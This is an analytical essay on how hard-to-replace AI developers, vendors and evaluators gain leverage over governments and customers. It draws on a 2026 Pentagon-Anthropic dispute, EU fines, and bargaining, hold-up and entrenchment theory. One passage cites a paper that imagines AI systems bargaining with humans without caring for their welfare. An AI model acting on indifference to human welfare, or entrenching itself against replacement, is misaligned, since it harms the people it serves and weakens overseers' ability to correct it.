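# Irreplaceability as a source of leverage for AI systems and their developers

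## Who threatens whom, and what it means to be hard to replace

Organisations that buy, regulate or build AI systems often try to control them by threatening to stop using them. The threat is weaker when nobody else can supply the same thing. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic, which develops Claude, to allow the military to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire with no human involvement. Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was close to cutting ties with the company, but a senior official conceded that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

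Anthropic had little to lose on the contract alone, which was worth up to $200 million when the company's annual revenue was $14 billion. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that the department carried out its threat anyway eleven days later, allowing six months for the move to other models. So a supplier can be hard to replace and still lose the customer. Before a threat is carried out, its force depends on whether the supplier believes it. The supplier has reason to believe it only if the customer would be better off carrying it out than backing down after a refusal.

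This leverage does not depend on who is in the right. A developer that customers cannot easily drop can resist demands to add safeguards just as well as demands to remove them.

### Overseers, targets and consequences

Here, an overseer is anyone who can impose consequences on an AI system, its developer or the organisation that tests it. Overseers include customers and regulators. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws. A developer also oversees its own models, since it can retrain, restrict or retire them.

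Evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, have less leverage. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and that their independence depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. This leaves them open to pressure themselves. The Trump administration at one point asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before release. It had dropped the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

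The consequences an overseer can threaten differ a good deal in what they cost the overseer itself.

Irreplaceability most directly weakens replacement threats, because an overseer that drops the target loses everything the target supplied. The overseer can harm the target more, but that doesn't get it a substitute any sooner. For example, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require every company doing business with the military to certify that it did not use Claude in its own work.

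**Suspending** causes the same loss for a shorter time. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and the public lost access to the models altogether. The government lifted the controls on June 30, DW reported. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the interval working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The public record does not show whether Anthropic's concessions or the harm of going without the models ended the suspension.

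**Fining** a developer leaves its model in service. The EU's AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Axios put Anthropic's revenue at $14 billion, and 3 percent of that is $420 million, about twice the Pentagon contract. The regulator loses nothing directly by imposing a fine. But a developer can respond to heavy regulation by keeping its models out of the country, and fear of that can deter a regulator from making any demands. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing of frontier models because a British law requiring it could restrict access to technology developed overseas.

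The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical dialogue with developers as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the theory of responsive regulation to explain that milder steps work only if the developer thinks harsher ones could follow. They cite the Swiss financial regulator as a warning. It had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concern for years, but never used the strongest power before the bank collapsed.

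**Withholding approval** is easier for the overseer than withdrawal, because no one has yet built anything on an unreleased model. According to Mondaq's summary, a US executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before wider release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the controls on Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events fits its reading. In October its vice president Adam Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still had not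 published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a developer must do to pass.

**Compulsion** means forcing the supplier to serve on set terms, by law or takeover. The Pentagon threatened this too. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials spoke of invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to use the software without the company's agreement. Anthropic's public statement listed the same threat, along with removal and the supply-chain label. Threatening both the label and the Act is odd, because the label treats Claude as a hazard to the military, while the Act would be worth invoking only if the military needed Claude. Compulsion is the only threat here that becomes more attractive to an overseer as the target gets harder to replace, since the overseer keeps the supply.

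### How an organisation comes to depend on a model

Most customers never hold a copy of the model they use. Their software sends text to servers that run the model and return an answer. Customers write prompts, which are standing instructions that staff adjust until one particular model follows them well. They also connect the model to tools, such as a database it can search, and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) proposes measuring how tightly a customer is bound to its provider by counting these provider-specific pieces, along with the cost of moving data out and retraining.

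Some of the pieces do not transfer. An embedding, for instance, is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a document. One model's embeddings don't work with another model, so the customer has to recompute them for the whole archive. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that engineers may have to rebuild their workflows and staff may have to learn a new system. Someone must then test the result. Together, these one-time burdens make up the switching cost.

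Government and other sensitive settings also require approval, which takes time however good the model is. A model can work on classified material only inside systems that the authorities have approved for it, and the developer often gets access through a contractor that already has such systems. Gizmodo noted that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through third-party providers such as the software company Palantir.

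Dependence also lets the supplier threaten the customer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists ways a commercial supplier can shape what a military is able to do, even though the supplier has no command authority. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour with an update, or suspend, narrow or reprice access. Once an institution has arranged its work around one family of models, the possibility of withdrawal alone strengthens the supplier's bargaining position.

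A customer can avoid much of this by planning ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Pentagon's label took effect in March 2026, the arms maker Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't rely on a single vendor of language models for any part of its work.

### Three forms of irreplaceability

Irreplaceability is the degree to which the overseer lacks a substitute that would provide similar value in time and at a cost the overseer can bear. It comes in three forms.

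A model may have abilities that no other model has. Anthropic's Mythos was in something like this position in April 2026, when the company announced it with hacking abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Such a model has no substitute until a competitor builds a model with similar abilities.

A vendor may be the only one able to serve a particular setting, as Anthropic was with Claude on the classified networks. Claude also had some lead in quality. A senior administration official told Axios that competing models were "just behind" in specialised government applications, which complicated an abrupt switch. A vendor's hold on a setting can end quickly. Claude was the only model on the classified networks in mid-February, but by March 6 Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that this had been true "until recently".

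An evaluator may be hard to replace because it is the only one people trust. A second laboratory that ran the same tests would not be a substitute if regulators and buyers gave its findings no weight.

A hospital may find a model, its vendor or the laboratory that tests it hard to replace, even if the others are easy to replace. Suppose one model reads a rare kind of scan far better than any other, and it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters. A dozen hosting companies can run it, so the hospital needs the model but can drop any company that supplies it, and the developer cannot cut off its access. Now suppose instead that six models read the scans equally well, but only one vendor has passed the hospital's security review, which takes nine months. No single model is essential, but the vendor is hard to replace for at least nine months. Or suppose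 that good models and approved vendors are both plentiful, but the hospital's insurer accepts safety reports from only one testing laboratory. The hospital can then drop any supplier, but it has to keep on good terms with the laboratory.

### Market share, lock-in and "too big to fail"

How hard a supplier is to replace depends on how many other suppliers a given customer could actually use. People often confuse this with size, but market share is a poor guide to what any one customer would lose by leaving. Anthropic said in early 2026 that eight of the ten biggest US companies used Claude, but a company among them that also keeps a rival model running could leave without much trouble. The Pentagon contract was harder to unwind, though it made up a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) argues that a company deploying AI under contract negotiates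 from a weaker position when it has only one viable vendor than when it has several.

Lock-in is one way a supplier becomes hard to replace. A customer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A supplier can also be irreplaceable without lock-in, if its model is better than every alternative and the customer is glad to stay. Making prompts and data portable reduces lock-in by making it easier to move to an equally good rival, but it doesn't help a customer whose only alternatives are worse. A locked-in customer may still leave over a serious grievance, even if switching costs keep it from leaving over a small one.

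A firm is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that the government would feel bound to rescue it. The damage comes from the firm's debts and contracts, and its customers might lose very little if other firms sell much the same product. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, set off a public argument about this when she suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's enormous spending on data centres. She withdrew the word the same evening, as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. In a post that Dataconomy (2025)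 reproduced, he wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Sacks was answering a question about replacement, but the people who worried about OpenAI were concerned that its troubles would spread to other companies. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, said that if OpenAI stumbled, other technology companies would stop rushing to buy chips. The value of the chips would then fall, and lenders would take the loss because chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. Having five interchangeable models would not prevent those losses. Singh nonetheless doubted that the government would step in.

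Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks OpenAI wanted to seem too big to fail more than it wanted an actual bailout, because the impression makes it harder for a government to end its support and reassures investors in the meantime (Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*). He gives three reasons for the impression: the AI boom was holding up a stock market that the president cared about, OpenAI's deals had given many companies and foreign governments a stake in its survival, and AI is valuable to the country while the public had come to see OpenAI as nearly synonymous with it. Leicht agrees with Sacks that needing AI does not mean needing OpenAI, but he doubts the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's collapse.

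Against this he sets three doubts.

- Governments rescue firms for jobs or for strategic value, as with the carmakers in 2008–2009 and Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, and a crash would itself cast doubt on how strategic the technology was.
- Others could take over much of what OpenAI has. Data centres and engineers have other uses, and much of the promised spending has not happened yet.
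- AI is unpopular, and a bailout would be too.

Leicht concludes that a rescue was probably never likely, and that Friar hurt the company by saying aloud something that worked better unsaid. The point about reusable assets is the weakest of his three. A data centre can be leased to a new tenant and still bring in far less than its lenders were counting on, which is the mechanism Singh describes, and Leicht concedes that much of the valuation would be lost. The political points look stronger. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor goes further than Leicht and denies any parallel with banks, since technology firms fail all the time (Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*).

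The status protects a company from oversight only when a measure is heavy enough to endanger the whole company, such as a long suspension or a recall across a large market. A firm of OpenAI's size can survive losing one customer, so the status gives that customer no reason to stay. The firm would probably also survive a fine of 3 percent of turnover.

The debate over a bailout continued after Sacks's promise. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026), and Altman later discussed a stake in OpenAI with him, according to CTV News. In November the campaign group Revolving Door Project was still pressing Democrats to reject a bailout in advance (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government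 Shares in AI Giants* raised the concern that owning shares would make a bailout more tempting and regulation more awkward. A government that owns part of a developer bears part of the cost of any penalty it imposes on that developer, even if other firms could supply the same model.

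## Bargaining theory: when a threat to replace is believed

Economists call a threat credible if the party making it would do better to carry it out than to back down. Whether a threat to replace a supplier is credible depends on how much better the current supplier is than the best substitute, what it costs to switch, how long the overseer will need the service, and how much harm the current supplier's refusal does.

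### The tolerated breach

Suppose the incumbent is worth V a year to the overseer when it complies, and the best substitute is worth W a year. Switching to the substitute has a one-time cost of S, and the overseer needs the service for T more years. The incumbent now refuses a demand, and the refusal causes h of harm a year.

An overseer that tolerates the refusal gets V − h each year, or T × (V − h) in total. One that replaces the incumbent gets T × W − S. Replacing is better when

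T × W − S > T × (V − h),

and dividing by T and rearranging gives

h > (V − W) + S/T.

The right-hand side is the tolerated breach, the largest yearly harm the overseer would bear rather than replace the incumbent. V − W is the performance gap, or how much less the substitute delivers once the move is complete. S/T is the switching cost spread over the remaining years.

Take V = 100, W = 85 and h = 30, and vary the other two.

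| Switching cost (S) | Years left (T) | Tolerating yields | Replacing yields | Tolerated breach per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 140 | 130 | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 140 | 160 | 20 |
| 40 | 3 | 210 | 215 | 28.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 70 | 45 | 55 |

In the top row, the substitute delivers 85 a year and a non-compliant incumbent delivers 70. Over two years that advantage adds up to 30, which doesn't cover the switching cost of 40, so an incumbent that knows the numbers can ignore the threat. But a refusal that did 36 of harm a year would still get it replaced. A supplier that is hard to replace can therefore refuse up to a limit, and that limit rises with the difficulty of replacing it.

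Switching is a one-time cost, so it matters less over a long horizon, while a performance gap recurs every year. With ten years left, a switching cost of 40 adds only 4 a year to the breach the customer will tolerate, but the gap still adds 15. A customer that is merely locked in can therefore make credible threats if it plans far enough ahead, but planning ahead helps much less when the incumbent is far better than any alternative.

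When the end date is fixed, delay favours the incumbent. An overseer with three years left would narrowly prefer to replace it, but if the incumbent can drag out the talks for a year, the overseer would rather give in. The time needed for a handover also weakens the threat. Suppose the overseer with three years left keeps the incumbent running for six months while it prepares the substitute, as the Pentagon planned to do with Claude. It gets 35 from the incumbent in those months and 212.5 from the substitute afterwards, minus 40 for the move. The total is 207.5, less than the 210 it would get by tolerating the refusal, so a six-month handover is enough to make the threat empty.

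The formula also assumes that the substitute would comply. If every rival would refuse the same demand, an overseer that switches pays to get a model that is no better than the old one and also refuses.

A credible threat can still fail if the incumbent expects refusing to cost it less than complying. Say the contract is worth 20 to the incumbent and compliance would cost it 12. It probably doesn't know the overseer's switching cost exactly, so it has to guess how likely replacement is. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, it expects to lose 10 by refusing, so it refuses. At 70 percent, it expects to lose 14, so it complies.

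### Making a costly threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling studied threats that would hurt the person making them if carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that such a person can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. A house buyer, for example, might bet a third party a large sum that he will not pay more than a certain price. A seller who learns of the bet has little reason to hold out for more, because the buyer would lose by agreeing.

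In the top row of the table, replacing leaves the overseer 10 worse off than tolerating. The threat becomes credible if backing down would lower the overseer's payoff by more than 10, which could happen if it would be embarrassed after a public ultimatum. A law could also make the threat credible by preventing officials from backing down.

The overseer can also commit by paying part of the switching cost early. Suppose it spends 30 of the 40 on preparing the substitute before it makes any demand. That 30 can't be recovered and only 10 remains to be spent, so replacing the incumbent now is worth 20 more than tolerating it. If the incumbent then complies, the overseer ends up with 170 (two years at 100, less the preparation), against 140 if it had done nothing. If the incumbent refuses, the overseer replaces it and ends up with 130. In this example, preparation is worthwhile if the chance of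 compliance is above one in four. How well second sources work in practice is an empirical question.

Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into steps small enough to carry out. An overseer could move one department's work at a time and stop when the supplier gives in. This works only if the effort of switching can be divided the same way, which isn't possible if most of it goes into a single security approval.

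Committing to a position is dangerous when the other side has also committed to one. If the overseer has staked its reputation on getting a concession and the supplier has staked its own on refusing, the relationship can end even though both would have preferred a compromise.

### Why a poor alternative may add no bargaining power

So far the overseer has either replaced the supplier or put up with it, but the two sides can often settle somewhere in between. The question is then how much an alternative improves the settlement. In John Nash's standard answer from 1950, each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if talks fail, and the predicted deal maximises the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, draws on Nash's later work to stress that the disagreement payoff depends on what each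 side can do to the other, as well as on what each would have alone.

When the parties are dividing money, Nash's rule gives each side its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left. Suppose a customer and a supplier can create 100 together, but if they fail to agree, the customer can get 30 elsewhere and the supplier gets nothing. The customer receives 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. If its alternative were worth 40, it would receive 70. Under this rule, every improvement in the customer's alternative increases what it receives.

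In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) thought that economists often applied this rule naively. An outside option is what a party gets only after it walks away from the relationship. They modelled the bargaining itself as a game, worked out the best strategies, and predicted that an outside option makes no difference to the deal unless a bargainer would be better off taking it.

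In the example, two equally patient bargainers with no alternatives would split the 100 evenly. A customer that could get 30 elsewhere would give up 50 by leaving, so the supplier can ignore the threat to leave, and the customer still gets 50. If the alternative is worth 60, the supplier has to offer 60 to keep the customer, but no more. Nash's rule, applied naively, would give the customer 80.

Binmore and his co-authors tested the two predictions by having people bargain in a laboratory over a sum that shrank the longer they delayed. The strategic prediction did better than the conventional one.

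Switching costs work the same way. In the top row of the table, cutting the cost of the move from 40 to 35 raises the value of replacing from 130 to 135. That is still below 140, so a well-informed incumbent has no reason to concede anything. Once the cost falls below 30, the incumbent has to reduce its breach or lose the contract. An overseer working on its alternatives may therefore see no return for a long time and then get a large one. If the incumbent is unsure of the numbers, the change will be more gradual.

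Later experiments gave the theory less support. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end, and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the theory predicted a bigger difference.

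Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. People still responded to their bargaining position less than theory predicts. This seems to be common in bargaining experiments, and it suggests that a supplier might not take full advantage of the tolerated breach.

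A supplier also has a practical reason for restraint, because it can lose everything if it asks for too much. Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995), in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, examined a game with this feature. One player claims a share of a sum while the other simultaneously either claims a share or opts out for a fixed payment. If the second player opts out, the first gets nothing.

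### Dependence that grows after the contract

Much of the switching cost comes from what the customer does after choosing a supplier. This creates a risk of hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use the example of a printing press to explain hold-up in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

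The owner of a printing press agrees to print for a newspaper publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and recovering the investment in it takes another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The next best customer at that location would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day that the owner was counting on, and the owner will keep printing because nobody else offers more.

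The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't quickly find another press would lose a great deal from even a short interruption, so the owner's threat to remove the press is credible, even though doing so would break the contract and a court might forbid it. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't. How hard a press is to replace therefore depends on how soon the customer needs it.

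Oliver Williamson had drawn attention to this kind of danger in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). A buyer may have many bidders before it signs a contract and very few alternatives afterwards, even if no competitor has left the market. In the running example, suppose that connecting either model to the customer's systems costs 40. Before signing, choosing the substitute would cost the customer only the performance gap of 15 a year. Once the customer has connected the incumbent and has two years left on the job, switching would cost it 35 a year, because it would also have to spend 20 a year connecting the substitute. The incumbent can therefore demand up to 20 a year more than it could before signing.

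A detailed contract can reduce the danger, but it is expensive to write and enforce. Klein and colleagues point out that for some assets it may be impossible to specify every element of quality, and that a party can use the delay caused by litigation as leverage. Both problems look at least as serious for AI models, since it is hard to write down how a model should behave on every request. The other remedies they discuss are the prospect of losing future business, standby facilities, and bringing both assets under one owner.

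Preparing a standby facility may damage relations with the current supplier. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which standard theory predicted that a seller would gain by investing in an outside option. They suspected that buyers would see the investment as opportunistic and treat the seller less well, and the results broadly supported this. The finding may not carry over to an overseer that prepares a fallback, because the overseer is in the buyer's position and the experiment tested investment by sellers. Still, it is a reason to present a second supplier as routine insurance.

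The press owner invests its own money, so fear of hold-up makes it invest less. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue that people invest too much in becoming hard to replace when they can use somebody else's money. Their simplest example is a secretary who keeps the files in a way nobody else can follow. Company managers can do the same on a larger scale by expanding the businesses they run better than any likely successor.

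In the model, a manager's pay depends on the gap between the firm's profits under the manager and its profits under the best alternative. At the level of investment that is best for shareholders, investing a little more makes almost no difference to the firm's value under the manager, but lowers its value under a less able successor, who would earn less on the same assets. This widens the gap and raises the manager's pay, so the manager keeps investing. For example, a project that costs 10 might bring in 8 under the manager and 3 under a successor. The shareholders lose 2, but replacing the manager becomes 5 more expensive. In the model, only the manager's own shares in the firm limit this overinvestment, and many top managers own very little of their firms.

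The investment also has to be hard to reverse. Hiring more workers doesn't entrench a manager much, since a successor can dismiss them. A specialised plant that nobody will buy does entrench the manager, and so does the personal loyalty of valuable employees who might quit when the manager leaves. By the time the board considers a replacement, the money has been spent, and the board can only decide who would run the plant best.

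In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the board dismisses the manager only if a successor would raise profit by more than some amount C. C resembles the tolerated breach, but it depends on how lenient or inattentive the board is, and it is close to zero when the board is vigilant. Even a perfectly vigilant overseer has a tolerated breach, because it would lose something by leaving, and a lax overseer will put up with more.

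An AI vendor whose engineers build a customer's systems at the customer's expense has the same incentive as the manager. A coding model could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, if other models struggled to maintain what it wrote. The theory explains why a vendor might do this, and it is no evidence that any vendor has. (Whether lock-in also leads vendors to spend less on safety is a question for separate models.)

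Some remedies for entrenched managers would suit software contracts. Head offices limit how much each division can invest, which slows entrenchment but also stops some good projects. Another remedy is generous severance pay, which makes managers fear dismissal less and so gives them less reason to prevent it. A customer could likewise agree on orderly exit terms with its vendor at the start of the contract.

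### Leverage needs a supplier that rivals cannot undercut

A buyer can need something desperately without giving any particular seller leverage. Mohseni proves a version of this in a paper about what would happen if AI systems still needed human labour or chips but did not care about human welfare. The proof assumes that there are at least two identical groups, any one of which can supply the input. It also assumes that each group names the payoff it wants, the buyer takes the lowest bid, and the losers get their disagreement payoff.

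If the winner gets more than its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have had with no deal, a losing group could ask for slightly less, take its place and be better off. The bidding therefore can't settle until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the buyer depends on the input. If the groups have different disagreement payoffs, the winner can get at most the second-lowest of them. Suppliers can avoid this result by forming a coalition that controls the input jointly.

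In Mohseni's paper the sellers are people and the buyer is an AI system, but the proof also works when AI developers sell to a government. It supports David Sacks's point that the United States could need AI badly without needing any one of its five major developers. If the suppliers are identical, the performance gap is zero, and if moving between them is also free, the overseer need not tolerate any breach.

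Real developers differ from the ones in the proof. Their models are not identical, switching between them costs money, and a rival may not have enough computing capacity to take on a large customer at short notice. Any of these gives the incumbent some leverage. A coalition also does not need a formal agreement to be effective. If every developer independently refuses to remove the same safeguard, or to add one, the government has no other developer to switch to.

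### Who needs the relationship more

The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) states the general principle as an equation in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls. It falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so.

Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child moves in and befriends one of them. The child with two friends gradually starts to get its own way, though neither of the original children has changed. Emerson treats power as a property of a relationship, so calling somebody "powerful" means little without saying over whom.

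Dependence usually runs both ways, so a hard-to-replace supplier may still give in if it needs the customer more. A start-up that gets most of its income from one ministry is in that position, however good its model is. Anthropic was not in that position because the Pentagon contract made up little of its revenue.

Emerson lists four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more balanced, and an overseer could try any of them:

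- It can want less, for instance by keeping the model out of work that doesn't need it.
- It can find other suppliers.
- It can make the supplier value the relationship more. Emerson had prestige in mind, which costs little to give. A larger contract would do the same.
- It can join forces with the supplier's other customers, so that the supplier has fewer places to go.

How much a developer would lose if a customer left deserves more attention than it gets. Finding another supplier doesn't give a customer leverage if the developer would hardly miss its business. One small customer can't put much pressure on a large developer, but thirty governments that buy on the same conditions might.

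In a field study of procurement relationships, Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that a supplier's dependence advantage, where the customer depends more on the supplier than the supplier does on the customer, had no effect on performance. They did not measure whether suppliers obeyed their customers' demands, so the finding is only indirect evidence here.

### Consequences that need no substitute

The tolerated breach limits what an overseer can achieve by threatening to replace the incumbent. It doesn't limit what the overseer can achieve with fines, because a fine leaves the model in service and the overseer avoids both the performance gap and the switching cost. For the incumbent whose contract is worth 20 and whose compliance costs 12, a fine of 15 makes complying cheaper than breaching, even if no substitute exists.

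The supplier's freedom to leave sets a different limit on what fines can achieve. If compliance would cost the supplier 25, no fine will make it comply. It will pay any fine up to 20, but above that it will leave the market, and the overseer will lose the service it was trying to keep. If the overseer needs that service and can't replace the supplier, it has to keep its fines below the level that would make the supplier leave.

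In Mohseni's model, one party can gain leverage over another by withholding something it needs or by imposing costs on it. Imposing costs can work even when neither party needs anything from the other. But the costs have to be large compared with what the target can produce, so a fixed fine becomes less effective as a developer grows. For large developers, the EU's cap on fines at least rises with turnover.

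Liability lets people harmed by a model sue its developer, so the decision to act no longer rests with the customer. These people have no reason to care how much switching would cost the hospital or ministry that uses the model. But they have to show an injury, so liability is a weak response to a breach that only raises the risk of future harm.

A regulator can also block a developer's next model and leave the current one running. Suppose the new model would raise the overseer's benefit from 100 to 110 a year. The overseer would then lose 10 a year by blocking it, compared with 35 by replacing the incumbent in the top row of the table. The developer may lose far more if its rivals can still release their own models. The threat is weaker if the overseer badly needs the new model, for example to defend against attackers who already have something similar.

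Repeated dealings can make replacement worthwhile even at a loss. In the top row, replacing the incumbent loses the overseer 10. If backing down would encourage another supplier to start a breach that loses the overseer 6 a year, it would lose 12 over the same two years, so it does better to replace the incumbent and deter the other supplier. Klein and colleagues regard the prospect of losing future business as a major reason why companies keep promises that no court would enforce. This deterrent works only while there is enough future business to lose. Similarly, Mohseni argues that laws letting AI systems trade with people would support cooperation only as long as continued trade is worth more than breaking the deal.

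However, companies may be slower to build anything specially for a customer with a reputation for punishing suppliers, much as a press owner would be wary of a publisher known for cutting the agreed rent.

Finally, an overseer that cannot replace a supplier may threaten to take control of it instead. Suppose compulsion would give the overseer 95 a year, slightly less than willing service, at a one-off legal and political cost of 30. Over two years that yields 160, which is better than either tolerating the refusal or replacing the supplier. If the best substitute then gets much worse, falling from 85 to 50, the yield from replacement drops from 130 to 60, but compulsion still yields 160, so the supplier is no safer from being taken over.

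The economics of hold-up offers a rationale for government intervention. Klein and colleagues cite Victor Goldberg's argument that some government regulation protects a customer's "right to be served" by a supplier it has come to rely on. They prefer common ownership, which they expect to become more likely as assets become more specialised to one relationship. For a government, that would mean taking over the developer, or the part of it that the government relies on.

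The estimate of 95 may be too high for AI. A government can order a company to keep a model running, which is what officials had in mind when they raised the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but it is much harder to make researchers do their best work on the next version. If the compelled service is worth only 75 a year, compulsion yields 120 and tolerating the refusal is again the better choice. Compulsion is most useful when the government wants an existing model and doesn't expect to need many improvements.

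### Agencies as bargainers

The calculation treats the overseer as a single person who bears the whole burden of replacement and receives all the benefits. In a government department, the person who makes the threat is often a political appointee, while the burden of switching falls on analysts and engineers several levels down. A minister may give that burden little weight and worry a good deal about appearing to back down, which makes the threat more credible than the department's accounts would suggest. An official who expects to leave within a year has the opposite bias, because the disruption would come before they leave and most of the benefit would come later.

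Agencies also have trouble putting a value on h. The running example measures the breach in the same units as the model's performance. A real dispute may be about who decides how the military uses a model, and officials may refuse to trade that right for any number of analysts' hours. A supplier that looks only at its customer's switching costs will then underestimate the risk of being dropped.

Laboratory bargaining experiments can't settle how large these effects are, because participants usually bargain for themselves over a known sum of money, without an agency's procurement rules or internal politics. The experiments are better evidence about general tendencies. People respond to what they could get elsewhere, though often less than theory predicts, and they lose money by failing to reach deals that fully rational bargainers with complete information would have made.

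Real disputes are also hard to interpret. If both sides knew all the numbers, the overseer would never have to carry out a credible threat, because the supplier would comply, and it would not bother making an empty one. In most disputes that reach the newspapers, somebody misjudged the other side or had a motive the calculation leaves out. Cases in which an agency wanted a safeguard but didn't ask because it couldn't risk a refusal leave almost no trace. Shleifer and Vishny had a similar difficulty with managers, and admitted that it would be extremely hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers just do whatever they like. An agency that keeps a non-compliant supplier may be trapped, or it may not mind the breach very much. Telling these apart would take an estimate of the performance gap and the switching cost from before the dispute began.

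## Formal models of lock-in and a vendor's safety effort

The bargaining calculation treats the harm from a breach as a fixed number, but a vendor chooses how much to spend on preventing harm, and regulators may struggle to prove how much it spent. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson model how lock-in affects that choice and conclude that a vendor whose customer can't easily leave will keep its paperwork in order but do less to prevent harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that better alternatives for customers lower a vendor's fees but leave its safety spending unchanged. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about how a vendor is rewarded for safety.

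### A customer that stops looking

Burnat and Davidson's model has a vendor, a customer and a regulator that follows a fixed rule. The vendor moves first and chooses its auditability, t, and its mitigation, e. Auditability is how much outsiders can check, through documentation or access for testing. Mitigation is the work that makes harm less likely. The customer sees both and adopts the system if auditability meets a minimum, such as one set by procurement rules. It then builds the system into its work, which creates a switching cost, and chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. If harm then happens and there is usable evidence, the regulator penalises the vendor.

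The chance of harm is θ without mitigation and θ − e with it. The chance of getting evidence is 1 − exp(−αt − βm), which rises with auditability and monitoring, though each addition helps less than the last.

The vendor receives a fixed benefit when the customer adopts. From this it pays for auditability and mitigation, and it also expects to lose

size of penalty × chance of harm × (chance of evidence + Δ).

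Δ is independent audit exposure, meaning the extra risk of a penalty that comes from testing by regulators or other outsiders who don't depend on the vendor's cooperation. The customer gets the value of the system, minus the costs of integration and monitoring and the harm it suffers. If it has evidence, it can recover a share of its loss equal to

δ/(1 + s).

Here δ is the share of its loss that a customer could recover if it were free to leave, and s is the switching cost. Burnat and Davidson call the result effective recourse. If δ is 1, a customer can recover half its loss when s is 1 but only a tenth when s is 9.

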